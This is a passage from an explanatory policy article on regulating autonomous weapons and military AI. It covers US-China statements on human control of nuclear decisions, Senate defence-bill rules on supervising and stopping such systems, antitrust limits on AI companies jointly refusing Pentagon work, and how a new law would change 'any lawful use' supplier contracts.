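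SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warned that states may be missing a chance to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with these wider discussions of military AI. Connecting them would help address decision-support systems, which the CCW talks leave out. But it could also help governments that want to avoid rules, by moving the subject to a forum where every commitment is voluntary.

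### Narrow promises between rivals

Rivals have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. The two presidents could agree because neither wanted a machine to make that decision, so neither had to give anything up.

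The Lima statement also clearly identifies the decision it covers, the order to launch a nuclear strike, which only a few people at the top of each country can give. But it doesn't mention the software that warns of an attack or proposes targets. A president could make the final decision personally and still start a war because an AI system had mistaken a test launch for an attack.

According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is much broader. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that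 neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The commander who sends twenty munitions over an inhabited district for six hours has kept the narrower version of the promise, because a human launched the operation. The broader version might require someone to approve every target, which would rule out the attack. American policy doesn't require that approval, and China's definition of an unacceptable weapon wouldn't either, so the narrower reading is more likely. That reading can't restrain either army much, because it permits every weapon they want.

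It may still be a useful start. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that on November 19, while Russian diplomats were holding up the talks in Geneva, Trump and Xi announced agreements with Vladimir Putin on nuclear risks. Russia evidently objects less to managing the risk of nuclear war than to rules on weapons it is using.

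The next agreement could concern accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or provoking each other, and Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Each side might promise to report a stray drone within an hour, or to keep drones that choose their own targets away from the other's nuclear forces. Governments might also agree to keep such weapons from armed groups, since no army benefits when individuals and criminals can get them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that such people can easily buy or build some of these weapons.

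### A law for American forces

Congress can bind the Pentagon without any other country's agreement. In 1992 it used the annual defence bill to halt exports of antipersonnel mines for a year, and it later extended the halt. Other governments adopted their own export bans, and the campaign for a treaty grew from these measures.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the 2027 defence bill. As the Arms Control Association describes them, the systems would have to:

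- let human operators supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The committee would also write the Pentagon's senior review into law, so that a new directive could not abolish it. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, and a central database would record failures and near misses. The committee would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would turn the American half of the Lima statement into law, but like the statement, it would not cover nuclear targeting, because the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban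 AI from that role.

These rules would not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. The committee also urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require anyone to approve each target. Republicans on the committee accepted the text, which came mostly from two senior Democrats, presumably because it regulates the weapons rather than banning them.

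The rule on supervision could still matter a great deal, depending on how lawyers read it. Nobody can supervise or take manual control of the drone that searches for armour by itself after jamming cuts its radio link. If the bill requires supervision throughout the attack, that drone is illegal, and the bill is stricter than the draft the UN experts discussed, which accepted a drone that disarms itself. If the bill only requires a drone to be designed for supervision while the link works, that drone is legal.

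The Senate's rules may not become law. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, and it leaves the details to the department. Congress was still working on the final bill in early December 2026. The testing office may also lack the resources to do its new job, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

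Congress could also use its control of spending. The Senate's separate spending bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion for defence and intelligence, including large investments in drones, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Such a bill could forbid the Pentagon to spend any of that money on weapons that select people as targets. Officials would find this ban harder to reinterpret than a duty to exercise judgment, but Congress would have to renew it every year.

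### Can companies refuse together?

A joint refusal by the leading AI developers would withhold far more from the Pentagon than Anthropic's did, and the government would find it hard to exclude all of them as security risks. But American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to refuse a customer, and in this case the customer is the government, which also enforces that law.

The closest precedent is a 1983 boycott by about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor clients at public expense. They stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal, although the lawyers argued that it was a political statement and that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients.

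AI companies could reply that they wouldn't be asking for more money, and a court might well find that difference important. But a safety argument might not succeed. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, holding that competition law doesn't allow an industry to decide that competition itself is unsafe. The outcome of a case about AI weapons would be uncertain, and few company lawyers would advise taking the risk.

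Companies can still act in parallel. One can publish a contract clause and others can copy it, as long as each decides for itself without an agreement. They can also lobby Congress together, which the courts protect even when the competitors lobbying would benefit from the law they want. Employees of different companies can sign joint letters, as those at Google and OpenAI did.

They could also write a technical standard through an open industry body. Under one possible standard, a model's server would release an order to attack only if it came with an operator's digital signature for that particular target. The server would keep each signature, so an investigator could later find out who approved what and how long they took. This wouldn't prevent careless approvals, and it would be useless on a drone that had lost its link. But a military might accept it, since commanders also want to know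 who ordered a strike. A voluntary standard is legally safer than a boycott, as long as companies remain free to sell products that don't follow it.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the companies involved a defence against antitrust lawsuits. A president who wanted common safety limits could use it to let companies agree on them. The present administration is very unlikely to do so, because it wants suppliers to accept every lawful use.

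None of these measures would bind a company that chooses to sell to the Pentagon, and one capable supplier is enough to undo most of the effect of other companies' refusals.

### How a new law would change existing contracts

An "any lawful use" clause leaves the limits to the law, so they change when the law does. Suppose Congress required an operator to approve each attack on a person. The table shows what would happen to one use, a large model that sends drones after individual soldiers with nobody approving the targets.

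| Supplier's terms | Under present law | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if the attack obeys the law of armed conflict | Not allowed |
| OpenAI's conditional limit | Allowed unless some rule requires human control | Not allowed |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Refused | Refused, and illegal with any other model |
| Open-weight model with no contract | No limit from a supplier | Illegal |

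If a statute set the limit, the Pentagon could no longer get the capability by changing suppliers or building its own system. No company would lose business to a less careful rival by respecting the limit. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to laws "as they exist today", but a new statute would bind the military whatever its contracts say.

A supplier would also be in a safer position. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after it refused to allow lawful uses, but officials would struggle to justify punishing a company for refusing an illegal use. Employees with security clearances could also report violations to Congress or an inspector general, since federal law generally protects defence contractors' staff who report violations of law to them. Reports that a company breached its own policy may not be protected.

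The Senate committee's text would change much less than this hypothetical law. A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" would support almost the same uses as before, apart from nuclear launch decisions and perhaps drones that nobody can supervise when their signals are jammed.

A treaty could have the same effect on contracts as a statute, but only where a government ratifies it. Ratification in the United States takes two-thirds of the Senate, and the administration opposes even negotiating a treaty. Even after ratification, Congress might have to pass legislation before American courts would apply it. If the United States stayed out, the treaty would change only the contracts of member states. A company that sold the same targeting software to Germany and the Pentagon would have to block the banned use for Germany but could leave it enabled for the Pentagon, and maintaining two versions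 would cost little.

The Pentagon would also interpret any statute before a court did, often in secret. Congress faced this problem in 2005, when it banned cruel treatment of detainees and limited military interrogators to the techniques in an Army manual. President George W. Bush signed the law but said he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander-in-chief. The limit on techniques was easier to enforce than the ban on cruelty, because an interrogator could check whether the manual listed a technique. But the Army wrote the manual and could revise it, much as the Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09.

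A law on autonomous weapons would work better if it set a test that an officer can apply and that doesn't depend on Pentagon policy, such as whether an operator approved the specific target. Someone outside the chain of command would also need to see the evidence. The judges in Washington were reluctant to second-guess Hegseth, and a supplier may not know how the military uses its model. The record-keeping rule and the database of failures may therefore be the most useful parts of the Senate text, if Congress gets access to them.

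An American law wouldn't bind the companies that supply Russia or China, and treaty opponents will say that it restricts only the United States. Congress could answer by letting the ban lapse if the president certified that an enemy was using autonomous weapons against people. That would give rivals a reason to hold back, which Anthropic's refusal didn't. But a president who wanted the weapons would be tempted to certify too easily, and Congress would have trouble disproving the claim because an autonomous strike can look the same as a piloted one.
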